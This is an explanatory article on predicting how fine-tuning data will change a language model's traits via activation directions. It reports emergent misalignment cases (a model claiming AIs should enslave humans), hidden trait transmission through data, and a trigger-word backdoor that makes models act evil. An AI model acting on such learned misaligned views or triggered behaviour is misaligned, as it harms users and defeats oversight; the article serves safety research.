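# Predicting Trait Changes from Fine-Tuning Data with Model Activations: How Accurate Is It?

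## What trait directions are and how a dataset is scored against them

Forecasting trait changes from activations is an AI safety technique for estimating, before training a language model further, how the training will change its character. The forecaster feeds the candidate training data through the current model and measures how far the model's internal activity points in a trait direction, meaning one associated with a trait such as evil, sycophancy (insincere agreement and flattery) or hallucination (making facts up). A high reading is a sign that the data will strengthen the trait. The technique goes back to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which calls trait directions "persona vectors" and extracts them from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

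In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset pairs prompts with responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. The developer usually wants to teach the model a skill or a tone, but training can also change its character in ways the developer didn't intend.

Emergent misalignment is the main reason to doubt that a developer can predict trait changes by reading the data or having another language model read it. The term refers to broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes but did not mention them. Afterwards the model gave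 misaligned answers to 20% of a set of test questions, asserting for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training data openly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, so someone grading only the responses could not have told which dataset would cause misalignment.

Trait changes from other datasets are even harder to predict by reading the data. Anthropic trained models on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and evil, sycophancy and hallucination all appeared. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such data in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, and gets a total of 144 clips instead of 72. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through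 hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that training a model on bare number sequences from a misaligned model can make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed 666, 911 and other numbers with bad associations.

The effect is hard to forecast. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it strictly, as a rise in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain and that is more than a loss of competence. The paper adds that the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and that part of it may come from quirks of the datasets and tests.

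### Activations and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. In the standard account, each layer of the model takes this list as input and adds to it, first from an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, then from a small network that works on each token separately (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026, *Steering at the Source*). A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers at that layer.

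An activation is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. For many high-level properties of text, changing the property moves the point in roughly one fixed direction. The method depends on character traits being among those properties.

### Extracting a trait direction

Extracting a trait direction starts with a plain-language description of the trait. Evil, for instance, is described as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. A strong language model uses the description to write the materials. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the original method, lists these as five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. Half the questions are used for extraction and half for later testing. One question for evil asks what to do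 with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *PERSONA* (2026) found that directions still worked well when compact open models wrote the prompts, so a leading model is not necessary.

The model under study then answers the extraction questions under both kinds of instruction. Under the evil instruction, it might advise keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Accounts differ on how many answers this takes. Izawa and colleagues count 200, one for each combination of system prompt and question, while *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* gives ten per combination, which would make 2,000.

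A second language model, the LLM judge, then reads each answer and scores it from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and separately for coherence. The first score is the trait score, which researchers also use later to measure how fine-tuning has changed a model. Izawa and colleagues found good agreement between their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and human ratings, as did Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), using the same judge, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A mean trait score can still be slightly misleading, because a mean of 20 may come from a model that is slightly unpleasant in every answer or from one that is pleasant in four answers out of five and extremely unpleasant in the fifth.

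At the extraction stage the judge works as a filter. It discards incoherent answers and answers that do not match their instruction, with the bar at 50 points in *Persona Matters* (2026). Moskvoretskii and colleagues regard this step as necessary for a meaningful direction. For each answer that survives, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of the response, which leaves one point per answer. The trait direction v is then a difference of two means:

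v = (mean activation of responses with the trait) − (mean activation of responses without it)

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction should cancel most of the subject matter. Any other differences between the groups remain, and these may include tone or length as well as malice. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of the direction, using the average over the response tokens, the average over the prompt tokens, or the last prompt token alone. It uses the response average, as the original recipe does.

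The subtraction yields a different direction at every layer, and someone has to choose. The usual test is steering. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer,

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and the judge scores the result. If adding the evil direction makes the answers more evil, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers tried every fourth layer, as Izawa and colleagues recount, and recommended layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Persona Matters* skips the search and takes a layer about halfway through the model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compared 53 traits in two other models and found no universal best layer: Qwen3-8B peaked most often at layer 20 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at layer 15. All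 these searches pick the layer that steers best. Whether that layer also gives the best forecast from a dataset is a different question, and steering cannot answer it.

The steering check has limits. Izawa and colleagues found that pushing a model strongly towards an extreme trait soon makes its text incoherent. Zeng and colleagues caution that a direction that steers successfully is not necessarily the only or complete representation of its trait. In one case, they could not extract a direction at all because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", which left one side of the subtraction empty. They instead extracted the direction from a publicly available variant that was less prone to refusing, and it also steered the original model.

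### Raw projection and projection difference

Once v exists, scoring a dataset is a matter of dot products. Take one training example with prompt x and response y. Run both through the model before any fine-tuning, and average the activations over the response tokens at the chosen layer; call the result a(x, y). The raw projection of the example is

R = v · a(x, y).

Kowal and colleagues call this quantity the Vector Filter. The projection difference needs one more ingredient, the natural response y′, which is what the model itself would answer to x before fine-tuning:

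D = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

A dataset's score is the mean of R or D over its examples. Each example's value is an average over its tokens, so a ten-word response counts as much as a thousand-word one.

Doubling the length of v doubles every score for that trait without changing the order of the datasets. When two traits are compared, however, a longer vector would inflate the scores for its trait. Scaling each v to length 1 removes this effect and makes the projection a distance along the direction.

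A two-dimensional case shows how much the two measures can differ. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let each dataset contain one example.

| Dataset | Response | Natural response | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For A, the response projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the natural response to 1.0, a difference of 1.0. For B, the projections are 3.0 and 2.9, a difference of 0.1. B therefore ranks as the more dangerous dataset by raw projection, but A's projection difference is ten times as large.

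This happens because the model's natural response to B's prompt already lies far along the trait direction, as B's training response does, and SFT can only teach the model what it does not yet do. Prompts that ask for a villain's monologue might produce this pattern, since any competent answer would look evil, including the model's own. Going from the natural response to the training response, B moves the model by (−0.5, 0.5), which is about 82 degrees from v, so little of the change is along the trait direction. A moves it by (1, 0.5), which is about 27 degrees from v, so most of the change is along the trait direction.

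Kowal and colleagues give the same argument against leaving the natural response out, and derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to a gradient-based measure of influence that takes more compute. The argument is theoretical. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) notes that the natural response may be irrelevant as a point of comparison when training starts from a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, or when training is heavy enough to make the model forget much of what it knew.

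### What the scores cost

Raw projection runs each example through the model once. Projection difference also requires the model to generate a new answer to every prompt, token by token, which accounts for most of the extra time. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 57 seconds for raw projection and 142 seconds for projection difference. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a single training example changes a model's behaviour, took 1,161 seconds, not counting a preparatory calculation that requires a lot of compute. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with raw projection and 39 with projection difference.

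Scoring a sample is often enough to judge a dataset as a whole. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* obtained similar and stable predictions from 1% of the data, using its own activation-based scores. But finding the bad examples in a dataset requires scoring every example.

A developer needs to find the direction only once for each model and trait. Zeng and colleagues report that a full steering sweep over five layers and six strengths took between 3 and roughly 13 hours per trait on a single graphics processor. For small models, forecasting is therefore not always much faster than fine-tuning the model and checking the result. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed a related forecast, which adds the data's average activation to the running model. It took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while a light form of fine-tuning on the same data took between 1,708 and 2,519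 seconds. Forecasting is more useful when a developer has many candidate datasets to decide on, or would rather not create a misaligned model to find out what the data does.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

A positive score, meaning a positive projection onto a trait direction, does not establish that the trait will rise. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that the direction may contain a large generic component that almost any dataset aligns with. The score therefore has to be compared with other scores, and claims of accuracy are based on different comparisons.

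One kind of claim is about ranking datasets on a single trait. For example, a researcher might fine-tune the same model separately on twenty datasets and check whether the datasets with higher sycophancy scores produced more sycophantic models. Anthropic's claim that its method predicts which datasets induce which traits is largely of this kind. The result is usually summarized as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order counts. Suppose three datasets have projection differences of 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0, and the models trained on them reach trait scores of 5, 10 and 60. Spearman's correlation is 1 because both sets of numbers rank the datasets in the same order. Pearson's is 0.92 because the trait score rises much more steeply between the second and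 third datasets than between the first and second. To count as a prediction, the dataset's score must come from the model before training. Some studies also correlate trait scores with the fine-tuning shift, the movement of the trained model's activations along the trait direction, which can only be measured after training.

A developer with a single dataset may care more about how traits rank by how much that dataset will increase them. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* frames the problem this way for 265 values, including "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report a Spearman correlation of 0.741 for one such ranking. The approach needs no earlier training runs on other datasets, but it assumes that projections onto different directions are comparable.

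Cleaning a dataset requires ranking its examples. If each example is labeled flawed or sound, the natural measure is AUROC, the probability that the forecaster scores a random flawed example higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the flawed examples score 3 and 1 and the sound ones score 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Binary labels don't measure how much harm each flawed example does, so Kowal and colleagues also retrained models with the top-ranked or bottom-ranked examples removed. A forecaster that works well on whole datasets may still rank individual examples poorly, because averaging over thousands of examples smooths out errors that matter when judging a single one.

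The most demanding claim is a forecast of the size of a change, such as that a dataset will raise the evil score by 15 points. Projections are measured in units of activation, and they can be converted into points only by using results from earlier training runs. The size of the change also depends on the training recipe, but the projection difference depends only on the data and the model before fine-tuning. It is therefore the same whether the developer goes through the data once or ten times, though the resulting models may differ a good deal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* acknowledges that its methods do not predict the absolute strength of a change.

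A forecaster can also give the probability that a trait will rise by more than some threshold. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of this form. Only about 22% of its test cases showed a rise, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time. The paper reports AUROC, which does not reward always giving the same answer, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and a constant answer of 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters with similar AUROCs can have different Brier scores. Two that used the same four signals ranked the cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.801, but their Brier scores were 0.206 and 0.134.

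## Why the score should predict learning, in theory

Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference by simplifying an influence function until no gradients remain. Each simplification adds an assumption, and forecasts are likely to fail where these assumptions don't hold.

### From an influence function to a projection

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z) for the loss on a training example z = (x, y), which is high when the model gives the response y a low probability. Let φ be some measurable property of the model. The influence of z on φ is the rate at which φ changes as z receives slightly more weight in training:

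influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying by ∇φ then converts the change in weights into a change in φ.

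The proof of this formula requires that the loss have a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that training continue until the model reaches it. Language models meet neither condition. The formula also describes a model that has finished training, but a forecaster has only the model as it was before training.

In an ordinary influence function, φ is the loss on a test example. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the activation along the trait direction on a test prompt, φ = v · a(x_test), so a positive influence means z pushes the model towards the trait. This assumes that the activation at one layer can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour. The score misses changes in behaviour that come from training the layers above, because these can alter the model's answers without altering the activation below them.

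Next comes the chain rule, which is exact. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at the chosen layer, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation coordinate responds to each weight. For the weights that feed into that layer,

∇φ = J_testᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g.

Kowal and colleagues then set H to the identity matrix, which leaves

influence ≈ −vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.

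Setting H to the identity treats every direction in weight space as equally easy to move in. If the curvature were the same in every direction, this would only rescale the scores, but if the curvature is uneven, it can also change their order. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found uneven curvature in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The weight directions that three misaligned fine-tunes moved along had about seven times the total curvature of matched random directions, and the curvature varied more than tenfold among them.

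Without H, the formula describes a single step of gradient descent, in which the weights move by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, and the trait activation changes by about −η vᵀ M g. This helps with forecasting because the change can be calculated from the model before fine-tuning. The formula still doesn't quite match what developers do, because most of them train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately.

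### The matrix M

M describes how a push on the activation for the training example carries over to the test prompt. Kowal and colleagues set it to the identity too, which leaves

influence ≈ −v · g.

The assumption is now that the push arrives in full and in the same direction, whatever the two prompts are about. If training changes only one layer's weight matrix W and bias b, and the layer computes a = Wh + b from its input h, then

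M = (h_test · h_train + 1) I.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) proves this for a model's output layer, and the algebra is the same for any linear layer. In this case M keeps the direction of the push, but the push's strength depends on how similar the two inputs are. Training the earlier layers adds a second matrix, as *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes, and that matrix can change the push's direction as well as its strength.

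Suppose a dataset of flawed mathematics has a projection difference of 1.0, a dataset of bad life advice has 0.5, and the model is tested on ethical questions. If the multiplier on those questions is 0.2 for the mathematics and 0.9 for the advice, the resulting pushes are 0.2 and 0.45. The advice therefore has more than twice the harmful effect, even though its projection difference is half as large.

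*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows the effect on handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 made the label "4" more probable for an image of a similar-looking 9 and hardly changed the prediction for a 0. Forecasts should therefore get worse as the training prompts become less similar to the test prompts, and they did in the retraining experiments of Kowal and colleagues.

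### Replacing the gradient

The last step replaces the gradient with a difference between two activations:

−g ∝ a(x, y) − a(x, y′)

where y′ is the natural response. Projecting both sides onto v makes the influence proportional to the projection difference D.

At the model's output, this replacement is exact on average. Ren gives the gradient there as g = p − e, where p is the list of probabilities for the next token and e is a list with a 1 for the training token and 0 for all others. If the model draws its own token from p, the corresponding list for that token equals p on average. Subtracting that list from e therefore gives e − p = −g on average.

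In a middle layer there is no such guarantee. −g is the change in activation that would make the training response more probable, while the activation difference compares the model's activations when it reads the training response and when it reads the natural one. For a good trait direction v, the two should at least agree in sign, because reading evil text moves the activation along v and steering along v makes evil text more probable. They may still differ in size. The natural response is also a single random sample, which adds noise that matters more for one example than for the mean of thousands.

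Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient itself in *Shifting the Gradient*. For evil training data, they computed the cosine between −g and the evil direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a positive value means that training pushes the model towards evil. The cosine was positive but small, averaging 0.0145 when they put neutral prompts in front of the data, so nearly all of the gradient lay in other directions. Yet when they forced the sign of this small component during training, the amount of evil that the model picked up changed as predicted. The component did not explain everything, however, because one method of protecting a model against evil data, which adds prompts asking for evil behaviour during training, worked just as well after they removed the method's effect on the component.

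Kowal and colleagues omit a minus sign twice in their derivation, but the omissions cancel and the final formula is right. They include the minus sign in their first formula and leave it out from the next one on, so they arrive at v · g instead of −v · g. They then replace g, rather than −g, with the activation difference. Anyone who implemented the intermediate v · g as written would rank the most harmful examples last.

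### Leaving out the natural response

Raw projection keeps only the first half of the difference, so

R = D + v · a(x, y′).

The extra term is the trait level the model already shows on that prompt. It put dataset B ahead of dataset A in the earlier two-dimensional example.

When two datasets contain different responses to the same prompts, however, the extra term is the same for both, so raw projection ranks them exactly as projection difference would, without the need to generate natural responses. Generating them is worthwhile when the prompts differ in how much of the trait they bring out.

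### What the score leaves out

The learning rate η multiplies every dataset's predicted change, so it affects the size of the change but not the ranking of the datasets, as long as the steps are small. The derivation ignores terms that grow with the square of η, so doubling the learning rate doubles the predicted change and roughly quadruples the error.

The number of steps is harder to allow for. As the model learns a response, p approaches e and the push fades, sooner for some datasets than for others. M can also change, but in the experiments in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the equivalent matrix for model outputs changed in size during fine-tuning while keeping almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99 to its starting value. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026)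 prove a limit on how far fine-tuning can stray from a first-order approximation. However, the limit loosens as training goes on, and the proof covers training with a squared loss and a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

Nadaf tested how long a first-order forecast stays accurate. For 75 clusters of test prompts, Nadaf calculated how much the first optimizer step would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one, then trained the model for 375 steps. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation between them was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375.

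That is good evidence that the first step predicts later ones, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish between datasets. Most of the correlation arose because some prompts were easier to shift than others, regardless of the training data. The forecasts for insecure code and for the same code with an educational framing correlated at 0.99 across clusters, and a first step on harmless chat pointed more directly towards misalignment than one on insecure code. These calculations used real gradients and did not set M to the identity, so there is little reason to expect a score that needs less compute to do better.

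The score also doesn't measure how consistent the examples are, because it is a mean. A hundred examples with a projection difference of 1 get the same score as fifty with 3 and fifty with −1, though only the first set teaches the same lesson throughout. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect consistency to matter in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated web text, and traced the shift to a concept that all the training examples share. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text to the training data reduced the traces substantially, and removed them in Llama 3.2 1B. If the added text scored zero, it would lower the dataset's mean score by only 9%.

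Training examples can also interact. In one task from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a model trains on distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities. A single distance does not identify the city, but a model trained on many can sometimes name it. A score that adds up examples one at a time does not account for this. In misalignment, Nadaf found that the same amount of bad data produced more broad misalignment when it was spread over four subjects than the separate effects could explain.

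### Fine-tuning as a fixed vector

A simpler reason to expect the score to work, which doesn't involve influence functions, is that fine-tuning may act like steering by adding roughly the same vector b to the activations on every prompt. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that if b is a multiple of the evil direction, training on evil data and steering towards evil are the same operation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the same connection starting from steering, by writing a steering vector as a change to a layer's bias.

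If training could change only that bias, M would be the identity. The first training step would set b to a multiple of the average of −g, and the trait activation would rise by v · b on every prompt. The fixed-vector account therefore gives the same score as the derivation but a different prediction about transfer. The shift would be the same on an ethical question as on a mathematics problem, so accuracy should not fall as prompts get further from the training data.

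There is some evidence that fine-tuning acts much like adding a fixed vector to a model's activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They recorded what the added matrices contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions all lay in nearly the same direction or its opposite. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, which suggests that a fixed vector captures much, but not all, of what training does.

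*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that small weight changes and small activation changes have closely matching effects. But the activation changes may depend on the input, so the result doesn't imply that the shift is the same for every input.

Even a constant shift might be hard to predict. For the tasks with code names, Wang, Engels and colleagues compared the vectors learned in training with the obvious guess, the activation for the real name minus the activation for the code name. The learned vectors had little in common with this guess, and they also differed considerably between random seeds. If the same holds for character traits, a model could become more evil through a shift that has only a small component along v.

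*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares the average activation shifts of 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. About half the length of each shift lay along an axis shared by all 24, so much of the movement reflected fine-tuning in general. With that axis removed, traits that are opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. A strongly negative score for a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model will learn the opposite trait.

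### Predictions to test

The theory makes several predictions that experiments can check:

- When the model and training recipe stay the same, datasets with higher projection differences should produce larger increases in the trait. Rankings should hold up better than forecasts of size, especially at high learning rates or over long training runs.
- Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining should weaken the trait, and training on those examples alone should strengthen it.
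- Projection difference should beat raw projection when prompts differ in how much of the trait the model already shows on them. When datasets share their prompts, the two should rank them alike.
- Accuracy should fall as training prompts become less like test prompts, and methods that compute M should lose less of it. If fine-tuning mostly adds a fixed vector, there should be little or no fall.
- Among datasets with equal mean scores, those whose examples all push the same way should change the model more than mixed ones. The score would miss this difference, so forecasts should be less accurate for varied post-training data than for narrow datasets built to instil a single trait.

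## Experiments that compare whole datasets

The most direct test of the method is whether it ranks whole datasets correctly. Anthropic ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it introduced the method. The method did well, but the datasets probably made the task easier than the one developers usually face.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's researchers built datasets that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the number of datasets as eight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which reuses some of them, lists seven: one for each of the three traits, two of mathematics problems, one of medical questions and one of political opinions. Most contain between 5,000 and 13,000 examples. Each has two flawed versions, one more severe than the other, and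 a version with sound answers to the same prompts.

The researchers calculated each dataset's projection difference for every trait before training. Afterwards, GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge and gave each trained model its trait scores. As *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes the result, the higher a dataset's projection difference for a trait, the more the training increased that trait. Anthropic concludes that the technique "does a good job of predicting" which datasets will induce which traits, but its announcement gives no correlation. (Correlating with the final trait score or with the rise gives the same answer, because all copies of a model start from the same score.)

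The most interesting case is the flawed mathematics dataset that raised all three traits. Anthropic calls it "Mistake GSM8K II", after a standard collection of school problems. Anyone could guess that training on malicious answers will make a model more evil, but few people would guess that wrong arithmetic will too. If this dataset's evil score was high before training, the activations contained information that the subject matter did not reveal. However, Anthropic's verdict covers all the datasets together, so a method could misjudge this one and still do well overall by getting the openly evil and sycophantic datasets right.

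### What a correlation can show

A high correlation is easy to get when researchers design some of the datasets to be harmful and others to be harmless. Suppose 12 harmless datasets have a mean projection difference of 0 and produce a mean trait score of 5, while for 12 harmful datasets these means are 3 and 65. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the projection difference and 10 for the trait score, and the two measures are unrelated. The correlation over all 24 datasets is still 0.9. Replacing the projection difference with a 1 for every harmful dataset and a 0 for every harmless one would give a higher correlation, 0.95.

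In this example, the score would not help a developer choose among datasets that all look harmless. A test is more informative when it includes datasets between the extremes, as Anthropic's partly does by using two levels of severity. Anthropic's separate experiment on selected examples from real conversations, including some that an LLM judge had not filtered out, is closer to what a developer faces.

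Data that looks harmless can also make models misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted human answers and one with the most downvoted. Both datasets made models broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. A good forecaster would have to rank the two correctly, and the ability to tell obviously bad data from a harmless control would not be enough to do that.

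The number of datasets also affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. For example, if an experiment found a correlation of 0.9 between the score and the trait over 24 independent datasets, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.78 to 0.96. With 8 datasets, it would be about 0.53 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.53, the score would account for only 28% of the variance in the trait, so 8 datasets are too few to tell whether the score is an excellent predictor or a mediocre one.

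Eight datasets in three versions each would give 24 points on a plot, but the points would not be independent. For example, three sets of answers to the same medical questions share their prompts and probably much of their style, so a forecast that is right for one version is more likely to be right for the others. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between the interval for 8 independent points and the interval for 24. Repeating the test on a second model checks whether the result depends on the model, but it does not add any datasets.

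When versions of a dataset share the same prompts, any difference between them must come from the responses. But these versions can't be used to test whether projection difference predicts better than raw projection, because the two measures rank them identically.

Anthropic's claim is also about which traits a dataset induces, which a separate correlation for each trait does not fully test. If flawed datasets tend to raise all three traits together, as the mathematics dataset did, the sycophancy score might predict evil nearly as well as the evil score does. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a forecaster that reads the training data as text. Its predictions depended almost entirely on how strongly a dataset encouraged its worst kind of misbehaviour, whichever kind that was, and very little on the particular failure it was supposed to predict. To show that a trait direction is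 specific, researchers would have to check that it predicts its own trait better than the other directions do.

#### Fitting and forecasting

A correlation describes how well a line fits existing results, but predicting a new case is harder. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, using a different predictor. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and used the rate of bad answers in that subject to predict the rate in others, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation of the rates, a straight line fitted to the pooled results explained at least 90% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9) for each of the fourteen pairs of subjects in the main comparison.

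They then fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. One reason for the lower value is that the slope can differ considerably between models. When the training data was about extreme sports and the test was about medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

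This predictor also had an advantage over any forecast from training data, because Mukherjee and colleagues had already trained the model and seen how it behaved in one subject. To test activation scores in the same way, researchers would leave out one dataset at a time, with all its versions, and predict the trait score of the model trained on it.

Chen and colleagues built a more demanding collection of 32 datasets to test their forecasters. Ten target a particular failure, and six contain harmless questions and answers. The other sixteen come from two real post-training collections, either clean or with bad examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, so the collection includes cases between harmless and harmful. They count a failure as having increased only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. They also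 test the forecasters on models and datasets that weren't used to fit them. The design doesn't depend on reading text, so it would also work for testing activation scores.

### Forecasts and shifts measured after training

Some studies use "projection difference" for something that researchers can measure only after training. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer 6,000 health questions in the character of an evil assistant. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and another on incorrect health advice that had no particular character. The evil answers produced the larger projection difference along the evil direction and the more evil model. Su and colleagues present this as evidence that the effects of training can be anticipated from the data. But they calculated their projection difference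 by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, so it is a fine-tuning shift rather than a forecast.

A fine-tuning shift should correlate with the trait score even if forecasting doesn't work, because both are measured on the same trained model. The evil direction comes from activations on evil answers, so a model that has started to give evil answers will tend to have activations further along that direction. The shift may still be useful for monitoring, because a developer can check it during training and stop early.

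The study also compares only two datasets in this experiment, so most of the relationship in the plot could come from the gap between two groups, even though the plot contains many examples. GPT-5's instructions to be evil closely resemble the instructions that researchers use to extract an evil direction, which would have made even a genuine forecast fairly easy. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from trait directions as correlational.

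#### Changed text and changed weights

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations because the model writes different answers or because its changed weights process the same answers differently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by having the original model read the fine-tuned model's answers.

In the table below, a stands for the original model's activations and a₁ for the fine-tuned model's. The original model answers prompt x with y′, the fine-tuned model answers it with y₁, and the dataset's response is y.

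| Measurement | Formula | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | Yes |
| Fine-tuning shift | v · [a₁(x, y₁) − a(x, y′)] | No |
| Part due to changed text | v · [a(x, y₁) − a(x, y′)] | No |
| Part due to changed weights | v · [a₁(x, y₁) − a(x, y₁)] | No |

The two parts add up exactly to the fine-tuning shift. The part due to changed text has the same form as the projection difference, except that the fine-tuned model's answer replaces the dataset's response. If a model reproduced the training responses perfectly, this part would equal the projection difference on the training prompts. A forecast therefore depends on the model learning to write like the dataset and continuing to do so when the prompts change. Correlating the fine-tuning shift with the trait score tests neither condition, because the shift is measured after the model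 has been fine-tuned.

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to give personal advice, including one that imitated human replies from online forums. When the original model processed this version's advice instead of its own, its activations shifted by 2.4 standard deviations along the impolite direction, 2.1 along the apathetic direction and 1.5 along the evil direction. The standard deviations were measured across the original model's own replies. Because the same model processed both sets of replies, the shifts came entirely from differences in the text.

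Another version learned from model-written replies that resembled the human ones in approach. Kumar and colleagues measured its activations along a direction that represents the default assistant character. The change in text moved the activations by only −0.06 standard deviations, and the change in weights by about −0.63. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the advice had become much less typical of an assistant, although the advice had barely changed by this measure.

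Kumar and colleagues caution that neither part identifies what causes a change in behaviour. The part due to weights can also mislead because fine-tuning may change how the model represents a trait. Some of the movement along the old direction would then come from that change in representation, and the model's character might have changed less than the movement suggests.

### How the choice of test affects accuracy

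A forecast's accuracy can depend on the test prompts. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The trained models behaved almost normally without the trigger, but their evil scores rose sharply when it appeared. If the evil half of such a dataset had a mean projection difference of 3 and the harmless half had a mean of 0, the mean for the whole dataset would be 1.5. A forecast based on that mean would be too high for ordinary prompts and too low for prompts with the trigger. An evaluation without the trigger would miss the rise in evil scores.

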